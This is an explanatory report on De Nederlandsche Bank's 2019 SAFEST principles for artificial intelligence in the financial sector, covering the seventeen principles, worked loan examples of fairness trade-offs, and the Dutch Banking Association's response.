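# De Nederlandsche Bank's 2019 principles for artificial intelligence in finance

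## What De Nederlandsche Bank published in July 2019, and why

On 25 July 2019 De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the central bank of the Netherlands, published *General principles for the use of Artificial Intelligence in the financial sector*, a discussion paper on how banks, insurers and other financial firms should use artificial intelligence (AI). About twenty of its nearly fifty pages give a short history of AI and survey its uses in finance. The last chapter sets out seventeen principles under six headings: soundness, accountability, fairness, ethics, skills and transparency, or SAFEST for short. Joost van der Burgt (2019), the paper's named author, calls them DNB's "preliminary view".

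DNB asked readers whether AI called for new rules and, if so, what their scope and form should be. It also asked what firms could already do to comply with existing rules. Comments were due by 18 October 2019. The reply from the Dutch Banking Association (NVB), *Response to the DNB discussion paper General Principles* (2019), bears that date. DNB promised to publish the replies, unless respondents asked for confidentiality, and to report on the outcome during 2020.

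Early readers were unsure what kind of document DNB had published. Regulation Tomorrow's legal blog post *DNB publishes general principles for the use of AI* (2019) called it a guidance document and, one sentence later, a discussion paper. *AI in the Dutch financial sector* (2019), a note from the law firm Clifford Chance, used "guidance" in its headline but described the start of a dialogue in its text. The Dutch trade magazine Computable wrote of guidelines that DNB would sharpen in 2020. The confusion is understandable, because DNB soon used the principles for more than discussion. DNB (2020) wrote in a position paper for the Dutch parliament, dated 13 February 2020, that the principles are not strictly binding on firms but are the starting point for its supervision of AI. A firm that departed from a principle therefore did not break the law just by doing so, but it could expect questions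 from its supervisor.

### DNB, the AFM and Klaas Knot

In the Netherlands, two authorities supervise the financial sector. DNB is responsible for prudential supervision, which means checking whether firms are run soundly and can meet their obligations. It also monitors the stability of the financial system and the integrity of firms. The Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM) supervises conduct, which covers how firms treat their customers and behave on markets. For example, a bank's model for deciding on mortgages would concern DNB if it lost the bank money by underestimating how many borrowers will default, and primarily the AFM if it rejected one group of applicants without good reason. The same model can do both, so the two responsibilities are hard to separate in practice. Van der Burgt calls soundness DNB's primary concern and fairness mainly a matter of conduct, but includes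 fairness because unfair AI would damage public trust in the whole sector.

DNB has no mandate over AI itself. It told parliament that it supervises the regulated activities in which firms use a technology, not the technology itself. The legal basis for the principles is the Financial Supervision Act, which requires "controlled and sound business operations". The act covers the control of business processes and risks, and holds firms responsible for work they delegate to others.

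Van der Burgt was a senior policy adviser on AI and financial technology who had spent four years at the AFM before joining DNB in 2015, according to the biography printed with van der Burgt's *Explainable AI in banking*. Klaas Knot was president of DNB from 1 July 2011 to 1 July 2025, according to Speakers Academy's *Klaas Knot*, an agency biography. The discussion paper contains no statement by Knot. In a speech to a conference of risk managers in December 2019, *Risks and benefits of modern financial technology*, Knot (2019) mentioned AI once, in a list of the forces behind new financial technology, and did not mention the principles. Frank Elderson of DNB presented them to fellow supervisors in Berlin in September 2020. In *Covid-19*, Elderson (2020) said that DNB was using the paper and the comments in talks with the sector, and mistakenly dated the paper's publication to "two months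 ago", about a year too late. Knot made AI the subject of a speech, *The AI adventure*, in July 2024.

### Forerunners and a companion study

Van der Burgt took the definition of AI from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. The FSB's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in financial services* (2017) had defined AI as the study and building of computer systems "able to perform tasks that traditionally have required human intelligence". This very broad definition covers machine learning, where a program derives its rules from data, as well as older software that reasons from rules people wrote.

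Machine learning comes in several forms. In supervised learning, a model trains on past cases with known outcomes, such as loans that borrowers did or did not repay. In unsupervised learning, it has no known outcomes and looks for patterns, such as unusual payments that may point to money laundering. Deep learning uses networks with many layers and can be extremely accurate, but the people who build such a network may be unable to follow how it reaches a decision. This leads to the concern with explainability, which is how far someone can make a model's workings, or a single outcome, understandable to a given person.

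On 12 November 2018 the Monetary Authority of Singapore issued principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, known as FEAT, for firms that use AI and data analytics. Cleary Gottlieb's *Meet FEAT* (2018), a law firm's note, described them as believed to be the first of their kind from a central bank or financial regulator. Van der Burgt credits FEAT as a partial inspiration for DNB's six headings, which keep FEAT's four and add soundness and skills. FEAT deals chiefly with how firms treat their customers. Its first principle, as reprinted in FIGI's *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy*, is that automated decisions should not systematically disadvantage individuals or groups unless the firm can justify the decisions. Soundness is an addition one would expect from a prudential supervisor. Singapore's authority wrote its principles with a committee of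 senior industry figures, according to the press release reprinted in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority of Singapore Introduces New FEAT Principles* (2018), while DNB published first and then asked the industry for its views.

The German, French and Luxembourg supervisors (BaFin, ACPR and CSSF) also published papers on AI in 2018, and van der Burgt draws on these mainly for their accounts of how firms used AI. According to France FinTech's *ACPR consultation* (2020), the ACPR followed a first report and consultation with interviews and technical workshops with a few firms, starting in March 2019. These covered money laundering, internal models such as credit scoring, and customer protection. Outside finance, the European Commission's expert group on AI issued its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* in 2019. Van der Burgt cites the guidelines as one sign that AI-specific rules might be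 coming, without predicting their form.

On the same day, DNB published a joint study with the AFM, *Artificiële Intelligentie in de verzekeringssector* (Regulation Tomorrow, *Points of attention for AI in the insurance sector*, 2019). The study defines AI more narrowly than DNB's principles do, as applications that analyse large and varied data with techniques such as machine learning. Software built on hand-written rules could therefore count as AI under the principles but not under the joint study.

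The insurance study offers ten considerations, all put as questions:

- Two concern the organisation: how an insurer can develop a policy on AI, and how it anchors that policy in the firm.
- Six are technical. They cover the quality of input data, the choice of model, the right degree of explainability, the avoidance of unlawful discrimination, the terms of outsourcing, and validation, meaning checks that a model does what it should.
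- The last two ask how to keep AI from unreasonably exploiting predictable biases in consumers' behaviour, and how to test whether society would accept its results.

The two supervisors had reason to ask questions at this stage because Dutch insurers were still experimenting cautiously. Insurers often used machine learning to support or check conventional statistical models. Its use was more advanced in fraud detection, where software scored claims and flagged suspicious ones, which a claims handler then usually reviewed. This is a simple case of a human in the loop, meaning that a person reviews the system's outcome before it takes effect. No insurer yet let a model decide claims alone. Insurers expected AI to matter more in setting premiums and accepting customers. The study discusses how this could affect solidarity, the sharing of risk among policyholders. More precise prediction might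 make insurance available to people whom insurers now refuse, or it might make low-risk customers less willing to pay for others. The AFM said both supervisors expected insurers to take the ten considerations as a starting point.

### Why finance needed principles of its own

Dutch firms were already using AI routinely by 2019. Van der Burgt's examples include an ING tool that helps traders quote bond prices, face recognition for new customers at Rabobank, and a car insurer that gives discounts of up to 35 per cent based on driving data. The French supervisor had found in 2018 that most systems in production dealt with internal operations, and that few yet affected decisions with high materiality for customers, such as credit scoring. (Materiality means how much an application matters to a firm's continuity or to its customers.) Supervisors therefore still had time to set expectations before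 the riskier uses spread.

Van der Burgt also describes cases of AI going wrong. In one experiment, a neural network learned to tell wolves from huskies by the background, because every wolf in the training pictures stood in snow. People make mistakes too, but he writes that when an AI fails, "it fails diligently, at scale". A lending model with a similar flaw would repeat it for every applicant.

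Van der Burgt grants that none of this is peculiar to banks, but gives several reasons why finance still needs its own response. The first is trust. Many people think of a bank or pension fund as something like a utility, and believe it has no business selling data that is a by-product of its service. A legal use of data can therefore still seriously harm a firm's reputation. A DNB survey that Knot quoted in December 2019 provides some evidence for this. On average, 11 per cent of respondents would consent to various uses of their payment data, and nearly 72 per cent would not. Banks still had trust to lose, however, since more than 59 per cent would rather let a bank actively use the data than a technology company.

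The second reason is that shocks spread between financial firms, which owe each other money and hold similar assets. The crisis of 2008 showed how fast trouble at one firm can reach the rest. Van der Burgt fears that a small incident could have large consequences once AI manages many transactions, especially if firms rely on the same or similar systems. The FSB had explained that if several firms trade on recommendations from models they do not understand, neither they nor their supervisors can predict how the models will interact. Many of those models had also been trained on data from a period of calm markets and might perform badly in a crisis.

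Dependence on large technology firms makes this worse. A few companies supply much of the AI and the computing it runs on, so the failure of one could disrupt many banks at once. Van der Burgt suggests that supervisors may eventually have to treat such companies as systemically important, a status they normally reserve for institutions whose collapse would endanger the financial system. DNB could do little about this alone because, as it told parliament in 2020, international cloud providers fall outside its direct mandate. The FSB also noted that AI development was concentrated in a few countries while firms everywhere adopted the results, and van der Burgt warns that firms might move their AI to wherever the rules are weakest.

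His remaining reason is that figures on Dutch mortgages, pensions and credit often describe only the Dutch market, so there may not be enough data for a model that needs a lot of it. Frequent changes in financial regulation also make old records a poor guide.

Some of these five reasons are stronger than others. Hospitals and power companies also depend on public trust and buy from the same technology firms, and small national data sets are as much a problem for Dutch medicine as for Dutch lending. The spread of shocks is the most distinctive reason and the closest to DNB's own task, but in 2019 it was a worry about the future. Knot told the risk managers that technology by itself did not, for now, seem to pose a material risk to financial stability. DNB also conceded in its 2020 paper for parliament that the risks of AI are often not specific to finance, and named ethics, explainability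 and bias as examples. It still opposed a single supervisor for everything digital, because it thought effective supervision depends on knowing the sector. That seems a better defence of separate principles for finance than the claim that the risks are special.

### Go, poker and the stock market

Van der Burgt also argues that AI might one day surpass people in trading, banking and insurance, because it is making great progress in two kinds of game that resemble them. DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten a world champion at Go in 2016, and another program, Libratus, had beaten leading professionals at two-player poker in 2017. Go is a game of perfect information because both players see the whole board, while poker is a game of imperfect information because players can't see each other's cards. He writes that the stock market is by design "a perfect information game", since all participants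 have access to the same information, and in a footnote he equates this property with the efficient-market hypothesis. He likens banking and insurance to poker, since customers know things about their finances and risks that the firm does not.

The claim about the stock market runs two ideas together. In game theory, a game has perfect information if each player, at every move, knows all the moves made so far. The efficient-market hypothesis is about prices. It holds that they already reflect the available information, so that nobody can use this information to earn more, on average, than the normal return for the risk. Write I for the information available today, r for the return on a share over the next period and r* for the normal return at that level of risk. The hypothesis then states that

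E[r − r* | I] = 0,

or in words, that the expected extra return, given everything in I, is zero. This does not require traders to see one another's moves, and they do not. A fund that wants to sell a large holding splits the order into small pieces precisely so that others will not notice. Traders act at the same moment, in ignorance of each other's positions and plans. By van der Burgt's own account of poker, they are playing with hidden cards.

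Equal access to information would not change this. Two people playing rock-paper-scissors know the same things before they throw, but the game still has imperfect information because each must choose without seeing the other's choice.

The hypothesis also counts against his conclusion. If prices reflected everything there was to know, neither a person nor a machine could expect to beat the market, and better judgement would earn an AI trader nothing extra. Such a trader profits where prices are wrong. The FSB described the relation correctly when it suggested that AI could process information more efficiently and so correct mispricing sooner, which might help make markets efficient.

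The weaker inference that AI will overtake people at particular financial tasks is still reasonable, and it does not depend on the stock market resembling Go. Libratus showed that AI can beat people at poker even though some information is hidden. But finance differs from games in other ways. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned by playing against itself under fixed rules, whereas a lender has one history of loans, made under rules that keep changing. An insurer whose customers conceal their risks is missing facts, and skill can only partly make up for that. AI had already overtaken people in speed. Van der Burgt reports that algorithms accounted for about 70 per cent of orders in some markets and attributes their advantage mainly to response and execution times, but does not claim that they made better decisions.

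If software takes over more of these tasks, supervision may have to change as well. Prudential supervisors traditionally rely on buffers of capital, which absorbs losses, and liquidity, the cash and easily sold assets that let a bank pay out when many customers want their money at once. Van der Burgt suggests that for AI "strong operational controls could be more important". He doesn't develop the idea further, but the reasoning is easy to supply. Buffers cover losses after the event, whereas testing, monitoring and a fall-back procedure might stop a faulty model from refusing the wrong customers or passing the wrong payments thousands of times a day. These controls address model risk, the risk of loss or harm because a model is wrong or misused. Capital still matters, though, because a credit model that errs in the same direction for several years leaves a bank with bad loans. Van der Burgt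 adds that supervisors will meet more firms that make their money from data instead of fees and interest.

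## What the seventeen principles ask of a financial firm

Each of the seventeen principles is a single sentence, such as "Train risk management and compliance personnel in AI", and comes with suggestions for applying it. Van der Burgt intends them to help firms judge how responsibly they use AI, and to help DNB judge which new rules would be desirable. Stricter rules that already apply to an activity take precedence.

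Van der Burgt believes existing law already covers many of the requirements. An appendix translates three articles of the Financial Supervision Act. Article 3:10 requires banks, insurers and clearing institutions to have a policy against conflicts of interest, offences by staff, and clients who could damage confidence in the firm. The policy must also guard against any other acts "so contrary to generally accepted standards as to seriously damage confidence". The rules on controlling processes and risks come from article 3:17, and the rule on delegated work comes from article 3:18.

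None of the three articles mentions AI, and van der Burgt doesn't match principles to articles, but most of the links are easy to see. Model risk falls under 3:17 and outsourced AI under 3:18. The principles on ethics have a weaker legal basis, because the catch-all in 3:10 covers only acts that would seriously damage confidence, while DNB wants firms to avoid harming customers even when the harm would be legal.

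### The grid of materiality and purpose

DNB does not expect a firm to apply every principle in full to every piece of software. How far the principles apply depends on the scale, complexity and materiality of the firm's AI, and on its role in decisions. Van der Burgt draws this as a heat map. The horizontal axis is materiality, from low to high. The vertical axis is purpose, and rises through five levels that he names but does not define. For a lender, they might look like this:

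- **Descriptive:** software reports how many borrowers fell behind last month.
- **Diagnostic:** it looks for the reasons.
- **Predictive:** it estimates the chance that an applicant will default.
- **Prescriptive:** it advises a loan officer to refuse.
- **Automation:** it refuses the applicant itself.

The principles have "limited" application in the bottom left corner and "integral" application in the top right.

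A bank model that refuses consumer loan applications without human review is automation, so it belongs at the top of the grid. Its materiality is less obvious. If the loans are a small part of the bank's business, a bad model would not threaten the bank's continuity, but a refusal can matter a great deal to the applicant. Van der Burgt puts continuity and customers on the same axis without explaining how to combine them. The sensible reading is that a serious effect on either is enough, since otherwise most of the principles might not apply to a small product, however much it harmed people. The loan model therefore belongs in the top right corner, where all seventeen principles apply in full. If the model only advised a loan officer, it would be one level lower, although an officer who always took the advice would make little difference.

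The grid has no thresholds, so two banks could place the same model differently. US lenders have nevertheless made a similar approach work. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers about how US lenders test their models for discrimination. Many said the firm first rates a model's risk and then sets the depth of testing to match. Models that decide on or price loans got the deepest tests.

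### Soundness (principles 1–5)

Soundness comes first because DNB is a prudential supervisor, and a bank that lends on bad predictions may eventually be unable to meet its obligations. Van der Burgt describes sound AI as reliable, accurate, predictable and compliant with the law, including laws outside finance such as the EU's data protection regulation.

Principle 1 requires compliance with existing rules, which developers should build into the AI application where possible. Core processes also need fall-back plans. For example, a bank whose loan model stops working should have another way to decide on loan requests.

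Principle 2 concerns financial and other prudential risks. People who know the business should help develop the model. For a model that predicts defaults, for example, Van der Burgt would involve experts in credit risk and in managing troubled loans. The firm can also limit the model's outputs, either with a floor and a ceiling or by sending cases that fall outside a set boundary to an expert. It should retrain and reassess the model periodically, especially after a significant change in the data, the law or the economy. It should write down in advance what counts as significant. Staff need a procedure for raising problems.

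The firm should also justify the measures it uses to judge a model. Accuracy alone can mislead. If 15 per cent of applicants would default, a model that approved everyone would be right 85 per cent of the time but useless. Van der Burgt therefore lists measures besides accuracy, including precision (here, the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted) and recall (the share of would-be defaulters whom the model refuses).

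Principle 3 addresses model risk in material applications. When choosing a model, a firm should consider how simple, reliable and explainable it is as well as how it scores on tests. Models for similar purposes should be consistent, so the bank should not use one estimate of losses to price a loan and a very different one to decide how much money to set aside. A human should be in the loop or "on the loop", which means monitoring the model with the power to step in. The firm should also regularly compare the model's outcomes with those of a conventional model. Our bank might run its old scorecard on the same loan applications and examine the cases where the two disagree, though the disagreement alone would not show which was right.

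Under Principle 4, data should be correct, complete and representative. Firms should set minimum standards, record problems with bias and integrity, and archive the original data used to train or recalibrate a model. An auditor could then reconstruct how the model was developed. Van der Burgt mentions selection bias, which is particularly bad in lending. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so its records don't show whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A new model trained on those records can inherit the old model's mistakes.

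Under principle 5, a firm must control the AI it buys or outsources, and apply the same policy to it as to its own.

Van der Burgt adds that soundness becomes particularly important when many firms use identical or similar AI. Suppose ten banks buy the same credit model and it underestimates defaults among the self-employed. All ten would make too many of these loans and take the losses at about the same time. If it overestimated defaults instead, a self-employed person refused by one bank would be refused by the others too. But all five soundness principles address firms individually, and none of the suggested measures asks a firm to find out what others use. A bank could hardly do so. A supervisor that sees many firms' models is much better placed to notice the overlap, so most of this work would fall to DNB.

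### Accountability (principles 6–8)

Principle 6 puts final accountability for AI with the board of directors. The firm should name one or more board members who answer for its AI applications and their outcomes, including those that someone else developed. Van der Burgt writes that firms should never use a model's complexity or their reliance on a supplier to limit their accountability. Principle 7 brings AI into the firm's ordinary risk management, with clear roles and systems that auditors can check.

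Principle 8 extends accountability to people outside the firm. If a customer or auditor asks, an expert should, where appropriate, review a particular decision, confirm or change it, and explain it. The expert should consider relevant new information from the customer once it has been verified. For example, an applicant whom the loan model rejected because of an irregular income could send in a new employment contract and have a person review the case.

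### Fairness (principles 9–10)

Under principle 9, a firm must define fairness for its AI applications and put the definition into practice. It can define fairness for groups, for individuals (roughly, treating similar people similarly), or both. Van der Burgt distinguishes process fairness from outcome fairness. Process fairness concerns how the model is designed and trained, especially how it uses personal attributes as inputs. Outcome fairness concerns the model's results, which the firm should measure, for example by false positive and false negative rates. The firm should document and justify any trade-offs between process fairness, outcome fairness and accuracy.

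A fair process does not guarantee a fair outcome. Van der Burgt mentions Amazon's recruiting software, which kept using proxies for gender after the company tried to exclude it. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examines about 80,000 personal loans from a US platform that approved and priced them automatically, without using race or gender. Loans to women earned the lender 9.1 per cent a year and loans to men 8.3 per cent, which suggests that women paid too much for their risk. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7 per cent, less than those to any other racial group, so their terms were relatively favourable. The lender withheld its risk score, so the researchers trained a model on the same inputs. That model overestimated the risk of women and underestimated that of Black borrowers. Adding race and gender corrected the errors, but a US lender that did this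 would break fair lending law.

The loan model can illustrate a difficulty specific to outcome fairness. In an example with numbers invented for this report, two groups of 1,000 people apply for loans. In both groups, the model refuses 80 per cent of those who would default and 10 per cent of those who would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default | 100 | 200 |
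| Defaulters refused | 80 | 160 |
| Good payers refused | 90 | 80 |
| Total refused | 170 | 240 |
| Share of those refused who would have defaulted | 47% | 67% |

By the measures van der Burgt gives as examples, this model is fair. Someone who would repay has the same 10 per cent chance of refusal in either group. But a refusal means different things in the two groups. In group A, more than half of the people refused would have repaid, compared with a third in group B. Group B could complain as well, since the model refuses 24 per cent of its members and only 17 per cent of group A. (A real bank would also struggle to fill in this table, because it never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid.)

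Better engineering cannot remove the conflict unless it makes the model perfect. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation that connects the measures. Let p be the share of a group that would default, v the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted, m the share of defaulters whom the model misses, and f the share of good payers whom it refuses. Then

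f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m).

If p differs between two groups, then v, m and f cannot all be the same for both groups unless the model makes no mistakes. Suppose the bank wanted v to be 67 per cent in both groups, so that a refusal meant the same in each, and still wanted to catch 80 per cent of defaulters. It could then refuse only 40 good payers in group A instead of 90. Even if it managed this, a good payer in group B would be more than twice as likely to be refused as one in group A (10 per cent against 4.4 per cent).

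Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending. Journalists had found that its error rates were worse for Black defendants, and the developer replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for Black and white defendants. These claims could both be true because the reoffending rates in the data differed, at 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants.

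Many lenders use a score, such as an estimated probability of default, instead of a bare yes or no. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that scores have the same problem. They considered three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** of the people in a group who get a score of 20 per cent, 20 per cent default, and likewise for every other score.
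- **Balance for good payers:** their average score, x, is the same in both groups.
- **Balance for defaulters:** their average score, y, is the same in both groups.

Calibration means that the scores in each group add up to the number of defaulters. For the two groups of applicants this gives

900x + 100y = 100 and 800x + 200y = 200,

or x = (1 − y)/9 and x = (1 − y)/4. Both can hold only if y = 1 and x = 0, which means that the model predicts every default perfectly. If the groups had the same default rate the two equations would be identical and there would be no conflict. The theorem holds however the scores come about, so replacing the model with loan officers would not help. Kleinberg and his co-authors did not recommend which condition to give up.

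Smola and Smola (2026) later extended the result in *The Pokémon Theorem*, proving that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify a model as fair, though approximate fairness remains possible. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that equal error rates and equal reliability can both hold if people change their behaviour in response to the decision rule. This finding is less helpful to a bank, because it has limited influence over why its customers default.

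*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) adds a useful result to principle 9. It shows that, for scores that are correct on average across the whole population, a weighted sum of two kinds of unfairness (unequal scores for people with the same outcome, and unequal outcomes for people with the same score) equals a fixed total. That total is the model's mean squared error multiplied by the difference between a group's share of defaulters and its share of good payers. In the loan example, group B makes up 67 per cent of defaulters and 47 per cent of good payers. Because the error rates are equal, the whole total comes from the second kind of unfairness, so people who receive the same decision default at different rates depending on their group. A more accurate model has a smaller total, so a bank that gives up accuracy to improve one fairness measure may increase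 unfairness overall.

The firm therefore has to choose a measure and defend it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the right one depends on the use. A bank that mainly worries about turning away people who would repay has good reason to equalise error rates, while if it uses the score to set interest rates, the score should mean the same for everyone. DNB leaves the choice open, which seems right for that reason. But van der Burgt does not mention the 2016 theorem, and the trade-offs he wants firms to document do not include the one between measures of outcome fairness. A bank could therefore follow all his suggestions without recording which kind of fairness it had given up.

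US experience suggests that firms left to themselves will choose different measures of fairness. Black and colleagues found that lenders there did so, and some interviewees blamed the lack of precise guidance from regulators. One lender considered a model low-risk if it did not widen the historical gap in default rates between groups. Many interviewees said their firms would accept hardly any loss of accuracy to reduce a disparity.

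Principle 10 is to review AI applications for unintentional bias. Where the potential impact on customers is material, people should review or monitor the system, and customers should be able to ask for a review afterwards. For the loan model, reviewers would need figures for whole groups, because no individual file can show that 53 per cent of the people refused in group A would have repaid. The bank must therefore know or estimate who belongs to which group.

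### Ethics (principles 11–12)

The principles on ethics go further than the law. Under principle 11, a firm should have an ethical code that covers which processes are suitable for AI and which models, methods and data it may use. Staff with concerns should be able to take them to an ethics commission or a similar body. Our bank might decide, for instance, not to judge applicants on health information inferred from their payments, even if that information predicts default well.

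Principle 12 is to align AI and its outcomes with the firm's legal obligations and its own values. The firm should decide beforehand which outcomes are acceptable, so that it cannot adjust the standard to fit the results. Van der Burgt also rules out AI that harms customers' financial well-being by exploiting their habits or psychological biases, even inadvertently. A model that learned to offer people expensive credit when they were most likely to accept it on impulse would violate this principle, even if it was accurate and treated all groups alike.

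### Skills (principles 13–15)

Under principle 13, on senior management, the board needs enough up-to-date knowledge or experience to understand the risks of AI in the firm's core processes, and managers responsible for AI need training. This supports principle 6, since a board member who does not understand the loan model can hardly answer for it. Under principle 15, the whole firm should be aware of AI, and employees who work with it in particular need to know its strengths and limits.

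Principle 14 is about risk management and compliance staff. Banks call them the second line, and they check the models that the first line develops and uses. Separating the two lines causes problems when models are complex. At many of the US lenders that Black and colleagues studied, only the second line could see data on race and gender. Some developers were told to change a model but were not allowed to see the test it had failed, so they did not know what to change. Training both lines, as DNB suggests, would not solve this unless they could also share results.

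### Transparency (principles 16–17)

Principle 16 is mainly about transparency inside the firm. The firm should document important decisions about its AI, the reasons for choosing a model, the model's limitations, and when to stop using the model. A firm may prefer an accurate model to one it can explain, but it must give good reasons, and someone at the appropriate level must approve the choice. If the bank replaced its scorecard with a neural network that predicted defaults slightly better, a supervisor would look for the justification in these documents.

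Principle 17 is to improve the traceability and explainability of decisions. Van der Burgt describes two kinds of explanation. A global explanation shows how inputs contribute to the model's outcomes overall, for example that past arrears count for more than income. A local explanation shows how an individual outcome would change if the inputs changed, for example that the model would have approved this applicant for a loan of €8,000 instead of €10,000. The refused applicant needs a local explanation, but principle 17 alone does not guarantee one, because van der Burgt joins the two kinds with "and/or" and adds "where feasible". The applicant would have to rely on principle 8, under which an expert reviews and explains the decision on request.

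Some models are too complex for either kind of explanation. Van der Burgt does not rule them out, but suggests that experts evaluate their outcomes periodically to learn more about how the models work. In a 2020 article, he wrote that firms and regulators must judge what level and kind of explainability each situation warrants. Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues, including van der Burgt, interviewed three banks and two supervisors in the Netherlands for *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021). The banks and supervisors differed on how far explanations should reach in cases that included consumer credit.

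## How banks, insurers and scholars answered

Law firms such as Clifford Chance mostly summarised DNB's paper for their clients, but the banks' nine-page reply, the NVB's *Response to the DNB discussion paper* (2019), comments on nearly every principle. The NVB welcomed the dialogue and called SAFEST a good starting point for further discussion. It supported using the grid of purpose and materiality to classify models and decide how closely to check them. It also agreed that banks' role in society calls for extra caution with AI.

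### What counts as AI, and whose rules apply

The NVB called the use of AI in financial services "relatively sparse", while van der Burgt had called it already widespread. They probably had different software in mind. The NVB objected that the FSB's definition, which van der Burgt had adopted, covers anything a machine does, and it urged DNB to narrow the term. Van der Burgt had written that later studies might need other definitions but that this one was adequate for a discussion paper. The grid also limits the harm from a broad definition, because the principles hardly apply to trivial software.

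The banks could have argued this point more strongly. Under principle 3, firms should compare their important AI models with conventional models that use no AI. But a conventional scorecard also does work that once required a loan officer's judgement, so it arguably counts as AI under the FSB's definition too. To apply principle 3, a bank has to make its own distinction between AI and conventional models, because the definition does not provide one.

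The NVB argued more broadly that most risks come from the activity, not the technology. It wanted technology-neutral rules, which set the same requirements whatever technology a firm uses. It thought existing policies and laws covered most of the principles, and that DNB should first examine whether the current requirements on governance and model risk were adequate. Van der Burgt had conceded much of this, but thought the rules might have loopholes and that society might expect more of firms than the law does.

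*Humans keeping AI in check* (Prenio and Yong, 2021) can be used to check the banks' claim. Prenio and Yong work at the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, but wrote in their own names. They compared documents on AI from nine jurisdictions, including DNB's paper, and found five common themes: soundness, accountability, transparency, fairness and ethics. These match all of DNB's headings except skills. For most of these themes, international standards for banks and insurers already set requirements that could apply to AI, such as independent validation of models and the board's final responsibility.

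Fairness was the exception, because Prenio and Yong found no banking standard that deals with it directly, although insurance standards require fair treatment of customers. EU consumer law prohibits discrimination, but a prohibition does not give banks a method for testing their models for it. The NVB was therefore largely right about soundness and accountability, but its argument was weaker on fairness. *Regulating AI in the financial sector*, a 2024 follow-up by Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues (in the version printed by World Commerce Review), suggests that the overlap with existing rules may explain why most financial authorities have issued no separate regulations on AI.

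The NVB also asked DNB to use SAFEST mainly for discussion and not turn it into a rulebook, which would apply only in the Netherlands and only to prudential supervision. Banks operate across borders and compete with technology companies that offer similar services under lighter rules. The NVB wanted global principles, or at least European ones, and asked DNB to agree on an approach with the AFM and the Dutch privacy and competition authorities. *Artificiële intelligentie in de financiële sector*, an undated NVB position paper, argues that these four authorities could supervise AI well enough within the existing framework if they coordinated better. It cites DNB's principles only in a footnote, as a good overview of how Dutch banks use AI.

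Van der Burgt also wanted international standards, but he and the banks disagreed about what to do until they arrived. He could not predict when that would be, and DNB had to judge the models banks were already using. Less than four months after the NVB's reply, DNB told parliament that the principles were the starting point for its supervision of AI. This went further than the banks had wanted, though it fell short of a rulebook.

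One of the NVB's suggestions would have improved the grid. It proposed separating models that could endanger a bank, such as those that calculate its capital or manage its liquidity, from models that deal with customers. It argued that fairness and ethics matter for the second group but are less relevant or even irrelevant for the first. Prenio and Yong later proposed a similar division. Separating the models would avoid weighing a bank's continuity and its customers on a single axis, as DNB's grid does. However, the two groups are connected, because under Principle 3 a bank should also keep its loss estimates consistent with its prices. If a model that no customer deals with overestimates the losses on loans to the self-employed, for example, a bank that prices consistently will overcharge them.

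### The banks on particular principles

The NVB asked what DNB's wish not to disadvantage certain groups would require, since many models exist to differentiate between customers. It said that imposing fairness would make models perform worse and that no relevant empirical studies showed the impact. It therefore thought it was too early for "fairness by design" and urged DNB to drop the technical specifications from principle 9.

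The principle contained little to drop, since it lets each firm choose its definition and measure. The NVB's proposal, equal treatment in equal situations, is close to the individual fairness that principle 9 already offers. The NVB did not mention the mathematical conflict between fairness measures, which would have been a better reason for caution. Even that would not justify waiting, because a bank that uses a model to decide on loans already treats groups in a particular way, whether or not it has measured how.

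The NVB also opposed a separate ethical code for AI, preferring to cover AI in banks' general ethical guidelines. It argued that ethics applies to everything a bank does, and that Dutch bankers already had an oath and a duty of care. A bank could probably satisfy principle 11 with general guidelines, since van der Burgt's suggestions refer to criteria in the firm's policy, not to a separate document. But the guidelines would have to mention AI, because a technology-neutral code cannot settle which decisions a bank should not leave to AI. Prenio and Yong singled out DNB's paper for raising this question of whether a firm should use AI at all.

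The NVB also objected to the phrase "financial well-being" in principle 12, calling it an undefined legal concept. It suggested that DNB drop the phrase unless it meant the duty of care. Van der Burgt could answer that the principles on ethics deliberately go beyond the law, but a bank can still fairly ask what its supervisor expects. Almost any loan affects a customer's financial well-being, and some loans harm it even when the bank hasn't exploited the customer.

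The NVB accepted that managers need training but thought the principles put too much emphasis on the board of directors. It wanted training across senior management and said policymakers and supervisors needed the same skills. The objection is somewhat persuasive about knowledge, since people well below the board make most decisions about a model. It is less persuasive about accountability, because the international standards that Prenio and Yong reviewed already make the board responsible for models.

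On reviews of decisions, the NVB pointed out that the EU's data protection regulation already gives customers the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, if these have legal or similarly significant effects, and that this right includes human intervention. DNB's principles go further, because a customer could also ask for a review when a model had only advised a loan officer.

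The second was about archiving. The NVB fully agreed with DNB that banks should keep the original data used to train a model, but warned that this could conflict with the legal duty to hold no more personal data than necessary. It asked DNB and the privacy authority to agree on a solution, for instance by explaining when a data set is properly anonymised. The discussion paper contains only the general principle that stricter rules take precedence. A bank following it would obey privacy law, but an auditor might then be unable to reconstruct how the bank built the model. This was perhaps the most useful of the NVB's detailed comments, because no bank could resolve the conflict by itself.

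In its last major request, the NVB asked supervisors to accept less explainability in return for better models. Most institutions calculated provisions and capital with traditional models, typically regressions, partly because people consider these transparent. Machine learning can find relationships that such models easily miss, such as a risk that rises slowly with debt up to a point and then steeply. The NVB wanted supervisors to learn how to assess machine-learning models and to accept that they cannot be as transparent as traditional ones. It added that full transparency may even be undesirable in fraud detection, presumably because it would help fraudsters.

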